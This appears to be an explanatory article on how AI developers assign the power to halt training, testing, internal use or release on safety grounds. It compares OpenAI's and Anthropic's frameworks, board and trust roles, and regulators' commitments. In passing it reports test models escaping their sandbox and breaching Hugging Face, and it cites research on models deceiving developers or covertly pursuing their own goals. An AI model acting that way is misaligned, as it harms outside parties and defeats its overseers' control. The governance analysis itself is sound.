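# Authority to halt AI projects on safety grounds: design, disagreement procedures and track record

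## What a safety halt is and where it can occur

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its tasks and permissions, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A safety halt is a decision, on safety grounds, to delay, pause, stop or withdraw a training run, an internal use of a model or a release. Halt authority is the recognised power of a person or body to order a halt, or to cause one by refusing approval. The companies that build the most capable AI systems test their models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities require which safeguards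 and who decides. Most of these frameworks include some provision for stopping work if the safeguards are not ready, but they differ considerably on who can halt work and who can reverse a halt.

### The stages at which work can stop

A model's development begins with a training run, in which many chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out how a halt would occur at this stage. The company would test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for improvements in training methods). It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin, so that training could safely continue during evaluation. If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level of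 risk were missing, training would pause.

A pause in training mainly guards against theft. A half-trained model has no customers, but a thief who copies its weights could finish the training, remove the safeguards and use the model to attack others. Some dangers can also be detected and addressed only during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a model that deceives its developers about its goals. A pause leaves the company's chips idle and delays the model and every product that depends on it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

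Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. It produces most of the evidence for a halt, but reviewers may also need to stop the testing itself. CBS News reported that in the summer of 2026 two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Halting a test protects outsiders like Hugging Face, who have no part in the test and don't know it is running. However, it also deprives reviewers of the information they need to judge everything else.

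Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. The paper's main concern is a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors, with wide access to the company's systems and perhaps fewer safeguards than the public version would have. A halt at this stage directly protects the company's code and weights, and indirectly protects everyone else. It also takes a tool away from the researchers who want it most, and a company that expects AI to speed up its research will think it is falling behind rivals. Customers and journalists don't see any of this, so there is little outside pressure for or against a halt.

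Most people associate safety halts with external release. Holding a model back at this stage protects its users and anyone they might harm with its help. It also delays revenue, may give a competitor a head start, and denies would-be users any benefit the model would have brought them.

A company can still halt a model after release if it runs the model on its own servers. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop supplying new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and in an emergency add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Fully withdrawing a model is far more disruptive than delaying its release, because by then other businesses have built products on it. A company cannot withdraw a model if it has published the weights for anyone to download. METR makes the broader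 point that deployment safeguards work only as long as the developer keeps possession of the weights.

The later a halt comes, therefore, the fewer risks it can prevent. A company that waits until release to ask whether a model is dangerous has already accepted the risks of theft, testing and internal use.

### Who takes part, and three degrees of power

A decision about whether to halt usually involves four parties. The project team builds the model and wants to proceed. The safety reviewers examine the evidence, which may come from their own tests or from tests others ran. An executive, often the chief executive, makes the decision. The board of directors oversees the executive and can in principle replace her. At OpenAI, the reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members come from across the company, and since May 2024 the board has had a Safety and Security Committee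 (SSC) that oversees major releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out its framework.

What the reviewers can do depends on which of three powers they hold.

- **Advisory review** ends in a recommendation, which the decision-maker may reject.
- **Required approval** means that work may not proceed until a named person or body has agreed.
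- A **veto** is the power to stop work that others have already approved.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday. On the Thursday before, its reviewers find that reworded requests get the model to write working attack code against hospital networks in 4 out of 100 attempts, above the company's limit of 1 in 100. They want two weeks to build a filter. The project team replies that the test is unrealistic and that a rival will launch on Wednesday. The executive sides with the team.

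Under advisory review, an executive can read the reviewers' written objection to releasing a model and release it anyway without breaking any rule. This decision is an override because it goes against the reviewers' recommendation. Reversing a halt that the reviewers had already ordered would also be an override.

Under required approval, the model can't launch without the head of safety's signature. He withholds it, so the model isn't released on Monday. The executive can argue with him or offer to release the model to a few vetted customers first. If the rules allow it, she can also appeal to someone above him.

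If the head of safety has a veto, the launch needs only the executive's signature. The executive signs on Friday, and the head of safety can still stop the launch on Saturday.

So far the second and third arrangements give the same result, but they differ when the reviewers are unsure. Suppose that by Sunday night the reviewers have not finished repeating the test and will not commit themselves either way. The launch waits if it requires their approval, but goes ahead if they only have a veto and haven't used it. A veto is more useful when new evidence arrives after everyone has signed, because people who have already given their approval may no longer be able to withhold it. A company can grant both powers, to the same person or to different people.

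Whether a review is labelled "required approval" or "advisory" matters less than the rule for overriding it. If an executive can waive a required approval at will, it is in effect advisory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced the company's first framework, clearly sets up an advisory review. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result.

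### Regulators' orders and ordinary delays

A regulator's order to stop has the same immediate effect as an internal halt, but it is legally binding. The company can contest the order but cannot lift it on its own, as it can with an internal halt.

Some legal rules fall between the two, because outsiders require a review but the company reaches the conclusion. According to the passages that METR reproduces, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice commit to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

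Ordinary product delays are harder to tell apart from safety halts, because companies explain both by saying that the model was not ready. A launch that waits for more servers or a better interface is not a safety halt, even if reviewers use the extra weeks. The useful test is whether the work would have gone ahead on schedule if the safety finding had been different. Outsiders can rarely answer this with confidence, and some findings are both safety and commercial concerns. For example, a model that exceeds its instructions is a hazard, and customers will also complain about it.

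### How company frameworks came to include halts

METR, then called ARC Evals, came up with the idea of a published framework in 2023. Anthropic's policy, effective from 19 September 2023, was the first. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. It also committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put in place the safety measures for their level.

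The policy also said what should follow a pause. If analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, the company would lock down the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would consider deleting them. The procedure is detailed for a first attempt, but it does not name anyone who orders the pause. The RSO was responsible for seeing that the company kept its commitments, but had no stated power to stop training. The RSO was to report quarterly to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

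Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, addressed who decides whether to halt. It rated risk on a four-step scale from low to critical. The company would release only models that scored "medium" or below with their safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. A dedicated team would report on risks each month. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would assess each case, and its chair would forward it with a draft of next steps to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, for a final decision. The board could then reverse that decision or order a different course.

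The board's right to reverse decisions was the strongest check in the document. The board could veto a leadership decision to proceed, but because the wording covers any decision, it could also lift a halt that the leadership had imposed. The SAG had much less power. OpenAI stated that the leadership could decide without the group's participation, so that the group could not "filibuster", and it called a pause in development or deployment a last resort.

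The framework ends with two example scenarios, the second of which concerns a halt in training. Because of a new prompting technique, the team forecasts that a model will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. The limit on further development takes effect only after the SAG accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees. The rule, though it reads as automatic, therefore depends on the chief executive agreeing that its conditions have been met. In both scenarios, everybody agrees at every step. OpenAI offered no example in which the SAG recommends a halt and the leadership refuses, which is the case such a procedure most needs to handle.

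Other companies followed. Sixteen agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR could compare twelve. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. In its edition of March 2025, METR had counted eight and seven; the additions are xAI for deployment and NVIDIA for development. Sorted by company, the December findings look like this:

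| Conditions for a halt, according to METR | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both development and deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

The passages behind these counts vary widely in strength. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Meta says it will stop developing a model that crosses its critical threshold if it cannot make the model safe. NVIDIA is counted only because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". xAI is counted only because it sets numerical limits for deployment, including a requirement that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI's passages on deployment let the SAG recommend stronger safeguards but leave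 every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, to the chief executive or a delegate.

METR's count is good evidence that the idea of a halt has spread, but weak evidence that anyone at these companies could halt a project. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve developers, judged the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4.

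### Reviewers who work for the people they may stop

Better drafting would remove some of the vagueness but would not change who employs the reviewers. Under OpenAI's beta framework, the leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board. Membership rotates every year, and the leadership may reappoint members. A member who recommends an expensive delay knows that the leadership will later decide whether she keeps her seat, and this can influence her even if nobody threatens her. She also depends on the project team for much of her evidence and will have to work with the same colleagues on the next model.

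Giving the decision to outsiders would remove that pressure, but they would know less. Stix and colleagues stress that very little information about internal deployment reaches the public, and an outside body without access would learn of a dangerous training run late or never. Employees see the test results first and know best what they mean. That is a good reason to keep at least some halt authority inside the company, even though these employees are paid by the people who want to launch.

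## Who may stop a project: the powers AI companies have granted

The table below shows who assesses the model, who recommends what to do, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and who appoints the reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI column follows version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The Anthropic column follows version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July.

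| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | Staff test the model and write reports; the SAG judges them | Internal subject-matter experts |
| Who recommends? | The SAG | No separate body; the experts draft a report and colleagues criticise it |
| Who decides? | The CEO, or someone the CEO designates | The CEO and the RSO; also the board and the LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role |
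| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | The policy names nobody |
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the SAG's members and chair | The policy does not state who appoints the RSO |

### OpenAI: a committee that advises

If the model in the earlier example, which writes attack code against hospital networks, belonged to OpenAI, staff would put their test results into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report would describe the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. Both reports would go to the SAG, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of company leaders. The SAG could recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones or a different kind of release. It would send its recommendation to the "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO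 or a person the CEO designates, who would make the final decision and accept any remaining risk.

The SAG's listed options do not include a plain "do not launch". When the group finds the safeguards insufficient, it is supposed to propose what would make the launch acceptable, and OpenAI wants those proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In the example, the SAG would probably recommend the two-week filter, or a release to vetted customers while engineers build it. An executive will find either easier to accept than a refusal. The approach works less well when nobody yet knows what would fix the problem.

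The leadership decides whether a model launches, but the SAG settles some matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and it judges whether a model has reached one of the framework's two thresholds, "High" or "Critical". These decisions determine which rules apply, since a model that the framework doesn't cover needs no review under it, and a model below both thresholds doesn't need the safeguards that go with them.

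OpenAI also kept its 2023 rule that the leadership may decide without the SAG, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule matters most when the reviewers want more evidence. The SAG can ask for a "deep dive", which gathers more evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold, for example through tests by human experts or a biology laboratory study. It can also ask for further tests of the safeguards. Either request could take weeks, but the CEO can approve the launch without waiting for the results.

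The CEO or the CEO's delegate still appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms, but version 2 no longer mentions consulting the board about these appointments. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG's recommendation can reflect the view of a single appointee.

The full board can reverse the leadership's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. Legal commitments outside the framework also affect the committee's powers. However, OpenAI does not require the leadership to notify the committee before a launch, or to tell it when the leadership has rejected the SAG's advice. If the committee first learns of a disagreement after a release, customers will already have the model by the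 time the board can reverse the decision.

Changes to the framework itself follow the same chain. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. The leadership can therefore loosen the framework that constrains its own launches, unless the board steps in.

### What OpenAI has changed since April 2025

Version 2 is probably out of date in some respects. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then the company had concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by mid-November 2026, so version 2 remains the best public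 account of who decides.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from that month, gives some idea of current practice. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Staff therefore can't start using a model for practical work until it has passed a review, whereas version 2 of the framework covered internal systems mainly when they acted autonomously and represented a substantial advance. This resembles required approval, but requiring a review doesn't establish whose refusal stops the model. The post is looser on that point than version 2, under which the SAG reviews every deployment in scope. OpenAI writes in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

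OpenAI wrote a second governing document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model within those levels "may be approved" for continued development, internal use and deployment. OpenAI does not name the approver there, but refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that sets out the chain described above. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks, but it has no stated power to stop a release.

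It is also unclear who does the assessing. The 2023 framework required a dedicated team to report on risks every month. Version 2 contains no such duty and refers to the people who develop the tests only as "our team". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, version 2 would not have prevented the leadership from disbanding the team. The SAG can only judge the evidence that reaches it, so a company could weaken its reviewers considerably by reorganising the testers, without changing anyone's formal powers.

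### Anthropic: an officer who must agree

Anthropic bases its decisions on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and which covers all its publicly deployed models. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under Anthropic's policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

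The RSO's duties separately include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. These decisions therefore require the approval of a named officer, who on paper has much more power than any member of OpenAI's SAG.

The RSO's power depends on what happens when the RSO and the CEO disagree, and the policy has no rule for that. Suppose the CEO wants to launch the hospital-network model on Monday and the RSO refuses to sign. The policy is most naturally read as requiring both to approve, so the launch would not go ahead. But Anthropic doesn't state this or name anyone to break the tie. The policy makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret it, so the RSO could rule that both signatures are necessary, but the CEO could object that an officer can't settle the extent of their own power.

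The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who may dismiss the RSO and on what grounds. It describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". Requiring two signatures offers little protection if the CEO can replace an RSO who refuses to sign, but a lot if only the board can remove the RSO. OpenAI's arrangement for appointing the SAG is weak, but it is at least disclosed.

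The timing of the reports leaves another gap, because staff may use a new model for weeks before Anthropic publishes a written analysis of it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule, not with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its staff use, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The RSO's duty to approve relevant decisions presumably covers internal use in the meantime. The next Risk Report discusses whether decisions about these models still appear reasonable.

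The RSO also has fewer fixed rules to point to than before. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, notes that the company originally committed to pause when its protections weren't ready. An RSO who wanted a halt under those rules could name the missing protection. Under version 3, a company decision to proceed depends largely on whether the benefits justify the risks. The RSO can still refuse, but has to argue that the CEO has weighed the two wrongly. Nathan Calvin, whose objections appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's list of updates records that in April 2026 the company responded to similar worries by clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. The clarification doesn't change the company's freedom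 to pause, and it gives no individual the right to order a pause alone.

Anthropic's policy requires executives to report their decisions to the board and the LTBT, but it gives neither body an express power to reverse them. This may be a gap in the document more than in practice, since a board can normally overrule the executives it oversees. OpenAI's board has an express power to reverse decisions, but the executives have no express duty to report the ones it would want to reverse. A board needs both the power to reverse a decision and a report of that decision before the launch.

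Anthropic has stronger safeguards on changes to the policy. The CEO and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. An executive can still ignore an inconvenient rule or interpret it loosely, but cannot rewrite it without the board's approval.

### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

Anthropic takes the final decision away from the CEO and the RSO in one situation. If an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk is what one company's model adds to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

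Suppose a new model could help a small team build a biological weapon. If the experts argue that the company's filters block nearly all such requests and that the remaining risk is very small, the CEO and the RSO can approve the report themselves. The board and the LTBT must also agree if the experts concede that the filters are unreliable but argue that a rival already sells an equally capable model with no filters. The two cases differ only in their justification, and the danger to the public could be about the same.

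The second argument deserves more suspicion. A company can use it whenever a competitor is careless, which may be most of the time, and two companies can each cite the other. It also depends on claims about a rival's safeguards, which outsiders can't easily check, and it supports launching, which the company's commercial interest already favours. OpenAI also lets other companies' models influence its safeguards, under its own conditions, but the same leadership still makes the decision.

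The rule has two thresholds. The first is met if Anthropic judges that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high and justifies proceeding even "partly" by marginal risk. The Risk Report must then also compare the company with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company did to alert the public and encourage regulation. Approval by the board and the LTBT is required only when the marginal-risk argument plays a major role. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major. In practice that will probably be the CEO and the RSO, since they approve the report in every other case and the RSO interprets the policy. A draft that relied mainly on filters and mentioned competitors in passing would not go to the board or the LTBT for approval.

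The exception gives the LTBT its only explicit power to block a decision under the policy. Its other powers concern information. It receives regular briefings, and since version 3.2, of April 2026, it can require an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of external reviewers. Those reviewers can comment and recommend but cannot stop a project. External review is also compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted, meaning that it leaves out important information. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT can judge a report to be significantly redacted, and it seems that any one of the four is enough. The policy has no similar rule that would let any one of them stop a release.

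### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's comparison found that all five of these companies have conditions for a halt. The power to halt work belongs to whoever decides that a condition has been met, and the conditions alone don't establish who that is. Microsoft, for example, promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, but the order could come from a safety officer or from the chief executive after hearing from the product team.

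METR lists accountability as a separate common element of the frameworks and defines it as an intention to have internal and external oversight that encourages the company to carry out its policy. A company could meet that definition with a yearly audit and board briefing, without giving anyone the power to stop a launch. The count of halting conditions therefore can't be used to fill in a row of the table above for any of the five.

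Numerical limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. xAI limits the share of restricted questions a model may answer, but someone still has to choose the questions, decide how hard to try to get around the model's refusals, and accept the score as final. Whoever does these things can halt a launch or let it proceed, even if the framework gives them no authority to do so.

### One officer or a committee

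An officer can act quickly, and everyone knows whom to ask and whom to blame. But the decision depends on one person's judgement, availability and courage. Anthropic adds to this weakness by giving the RSO conflicting jobs. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure it has enough resources, checks major contracts against it, receives reports of breaches and approves releases under it. Reports about the RSO's own conduct also go to a board member. Someone who has spent months making a policy workable for the company may find it hard to announce that a launch fails to meet it.

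A committee brings in people with different expertise, which helps because few people understand both virology and network security. Pressure on any one member also matters less. But committees tend to be slow, and because responsibility is shared, each member can assume that somebody else has checked a worrying result. OpenAI's SAG doesn't get the full benefit of being a committee because the same leadership appoints every member, the terms are short, and the chair can settle the group's view.

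Who controls appointments probably matters more than the body's size. One officer whom only the board can dismiss is more independent than seven committee members who all depend on the CEO for reappointment. Having a committee advise such an officer on technical questions would combine the advantages of the two designs.

### Advice or required approval, one signature or two

Requiring reviewers' approval protects against a CEO who doesn't listen to advice or is too busy to read an objection carefully. An executive can overrule advice by doing nothing about it, but if she needs a signature, she has to persuade someone or openly break a rule. The drawback is that reviewers may lower their standard so as not to be the people who always refuse. Reviewers who only advise can tell the CEO frankly that a model looks dangerous, because they don't have to defend an expensive delay on their own authority.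 This is some reason to keep reviewers advisory, though it assumes that the CEO listens to them.

Requiring a second signature makes a company less likely to approve a dangerous model but more likely to delay a safe one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approver wrongly signs off a dangerous model one time in five. If two approvers judge independently and both must sign, they both make the mistake in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases, or one in 25. If each wrongly refuses a safe model one time in ten, at least one will refuse in 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of cases, so the pair would delay almost one safe model in five.

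The calculation assumes that the two approvers err independently. If the correlation between their errors is r, and each wrongly approves with probability p, the chance that both do so is p² + r·p(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that is 0.12, three times the earlier figure. With r = 1 it is 0.2, and the second signature adds nothing. Two people who read the same report by the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. An RSO who owed the post to the CEO would tend to go along with her even after noticing something she had missed.

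Anthropic's procedure sends colleagues' critical comments along with the report, first to the CEO and the RSO and then to the board and the LTBT. This should reduce the correlation, because an approver doesn't have to rely on the drafters' account of their own work. A second approver would be more independent still if they received those comments first and wrote down a view before talking to the CEO.

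### Should the chief executive have the final word?

The first argument for giving the CEO the final word is speed. Results arrive late, models change between tests, and a committee may not be able to meet in time. OpenAI's ban on a filibuster reflects this worry. Anthropic had a related problem with its board. In October 2024 it moved away from having the board approve evaluations in advance because, it says, its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical.

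Another argument for letting the CEO decide is accountability, because the board then knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. When several bodies share a decision, each can say that it relied on the others. The CEO also controls the budget. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership that accepts the remaining risk must also provide the resources for safeguards. A CEO who learns that a filter needs two more weeks of work can therefore assign more engineers to it, while a reviewer without a budget can only withhold approval until the work is done.

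The most serious argument is that only the CEO sees the whole company. Safety reviewers look at what one model might do, but a halt also affects the company's revenue, research and position relative to its rivals, and some of these effects bear on safety too. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace for the industry, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. A reviewer who considers only one model would miss this risk.

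But Anthropic doesn't let its CEO and RSO accept a very similar argument by themselves. When the case for proceeding relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the LTBT must agree. So the company with the most developed version of the whole-company argument also treats it as the argument that most needs outside approval. This precaution is sensible, and it counts against giving a CEO the final decision in the cases where a broad view is supposed to help most.

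The basic objection to giving the CEO the final word is that her incentives favor going ahead. She is responsible for revenue, fundraising and the company's competitive position, and a delay immediately harms all three. The harm from a dangerous release is uncertain, may come much later and falls mostly on people outside the company. A conscientious CEO can still choose caution when it hurts the company. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's criticisms with a list of decisions that included delaying a model called Mythos, and thezvi, often critical of the company, accepts that those decisions required considerable sacrifice. But a procedure also has to work under the next CEO, and under the same one in a worse financial year.

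Another weakness of OpenAI's rule is that the CEO can designate anyone to make the final decision, including the executive in charge of the product awaiting release. The argument that the decision-maker sees the whole company would then no longer apply, and the argument that they are accountable would be weaker.

Accountability also depends on who can learn how a decision was made. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. An employee could therefore learn that the CEO had rejected the SAG's advice, while the public might see only the reasons for launching. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, though until July 2026 its policy promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

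Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its own approval procedure. For AI systems that can automate most AI research, it recommends controls strong enough to prevent any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around internal rules on using the models. The recommendation covers misuse of a model, not decisions to release one. But Anthropic thereby accepts that at some level of capability a company shouldn't have to trust its chief executive to use the system properly, and the same reasoning seems to apply to deciding that the system is safe.

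The need for speed justifies letting the CEO stop a project alone much better than it justifies letting the CEO proceed alone. When a model is breaking out of its test environment, minutes may matter, and the CEO should be able to order a halt without asking anyone. A launch can nearly always wait a few days for a second signature. The exceptions, such as an urgent repair to a model already in use, are narrow enough for a company to list in advance. A rule that lets the CEO halt work alone, but requires agreement to continue from someone whose job doesn't depend on the CEO, would keep most of the speed.

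## Making the power hold: independence, law and outside auditors

Suppose the company with the hospital-network model requires its head of safety to approve each launch, and he refuses to approve Monday's. The chief executive can still launch on Monday without breaking a rule, either by replacing him with someone more willing to approve it or by amending the policy over the weekend. His power holds only if someone other than the chief executive controls his job, his resources and the rules.

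A safety reviewer's independence probably depends most on who can dismiss him. If only a committee of the board can remove him, and it must give its reasons in writing, he can refuse to approve a project and expect to keep his job. Pay also affects his independence, though less obviously. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launches, or who holds a lot of company shares, loses money by refusing even if nobody is angry with him.

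A reviewer who depends on the project team for staff and computing power will end up running the tests the team is willing to support. Reviewers also need to see results without asking for them, because they can't ask about an incident they haven't heard of. A company can protect the rules by requiring the board's consent to change them, as Anthropic does. It could also specify that no change applies to a model already under review.

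The board of directors is the obvious body to protect reviewers in these ways, but many directors work part-time and depend on management for their information, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They need an independent ally inside the company. Internal auditors can fill that role, since they check whether a company's controls work and report what they find to the board. An auditor would check that every test result reached the head of safety and that no model had launched without his signature, but she wouldn't judge whether the hospital-network model is too dangerous.

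An ethics board, a standing group that promotes ethical conduct at the company, can add another layer of oversight. It can sit inside the company or be a separate legal entity under contract to it, and its role can range from giving advice to vetoing releases. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board adds little to reviews of risk management if the company already has internal audit, but a lot if it doesn't. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch mistakes.

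In one of the paper's cautionary examples, Google shut down an external advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of its members. In another, the taser maker Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its three-year-old ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. However independent Axon's board was, it could not affect a decision that never came to it. A review therefore has to start automatically when a model reaches a certain stage, rather than when the project team asks for one.

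### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board can have over an executive and removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The board's removal of Altman was not a safety halt, because the directors didn't order anyone to stop a training run or a release. They announced that they had removed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not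 required his removal.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The directors had said little in public about what Altman had done, so staff had little reason to side with them.

Other halts would not necessarily collapse in the same way, because delaying one model by two weeks doesn't force employees to choose between their leader and their board. But the episode suggests that a board needs sanctions other than dismissing the chief executive. Directors will hesitate to use a power that could destroy the company, and a power to stop a single release is much easier to use. The complaint about candour is also relevant, since a board that learns about safety mainly from the chief executive will struggle to notice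 omissions.

### OpenAI's commitments to Delaware and California

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring to Altman's removal and return. OpenAI, a nonprofit that controlled a business, first proposed to end that control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected. In October 2025 they accepted a plan in which the nonprofit controls a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

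Commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware in 2025 gave its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) legal backing. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had already announced that the SSC would be an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that could, together with the full board, delay a release. But the company could revise that arrangement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a stronger power as a condition of the state's decision not to object to the recapitalization. The SSC can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

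The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) contains the same power and adds several supports for it:

- The nonprofit and the corporation must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- On these matters the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
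- The SSC's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but may attend all its meetings. He receives everything regularly sent to its directors, and anything further they are sent about AI safety and security.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.

The approval right changes the process described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the leadership makes the final decision and the board can reverse it. If the contract is as strong as the memorandum suggests, both the SSC and the chief executive must agree to an important launch. Much depends on the contract's wording, however, and the memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract to the attorney general but does not require OpenAI to publish it.

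The memorandum leaves some gaps. It expressly gives the SSC power to halt releases, but doesn't settle whether the SSC can also pause training. The SSC could argue that a pause is one of the measures it may require, since it also oversees how OpenAI develops models. Kolter's right to information depends on what reaches the corporation's directors. If the chief executive rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice and doesn't tell them, this right alone won't ensure that Kolter learns of the disagreement.

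The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce the agreements. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". If OpenAI released a model that the SSC had halted, either attorney general would have grounds to act. But neither agreement lets them order a halt themselves, so they have no halt to enforce unless the SSC orders one.

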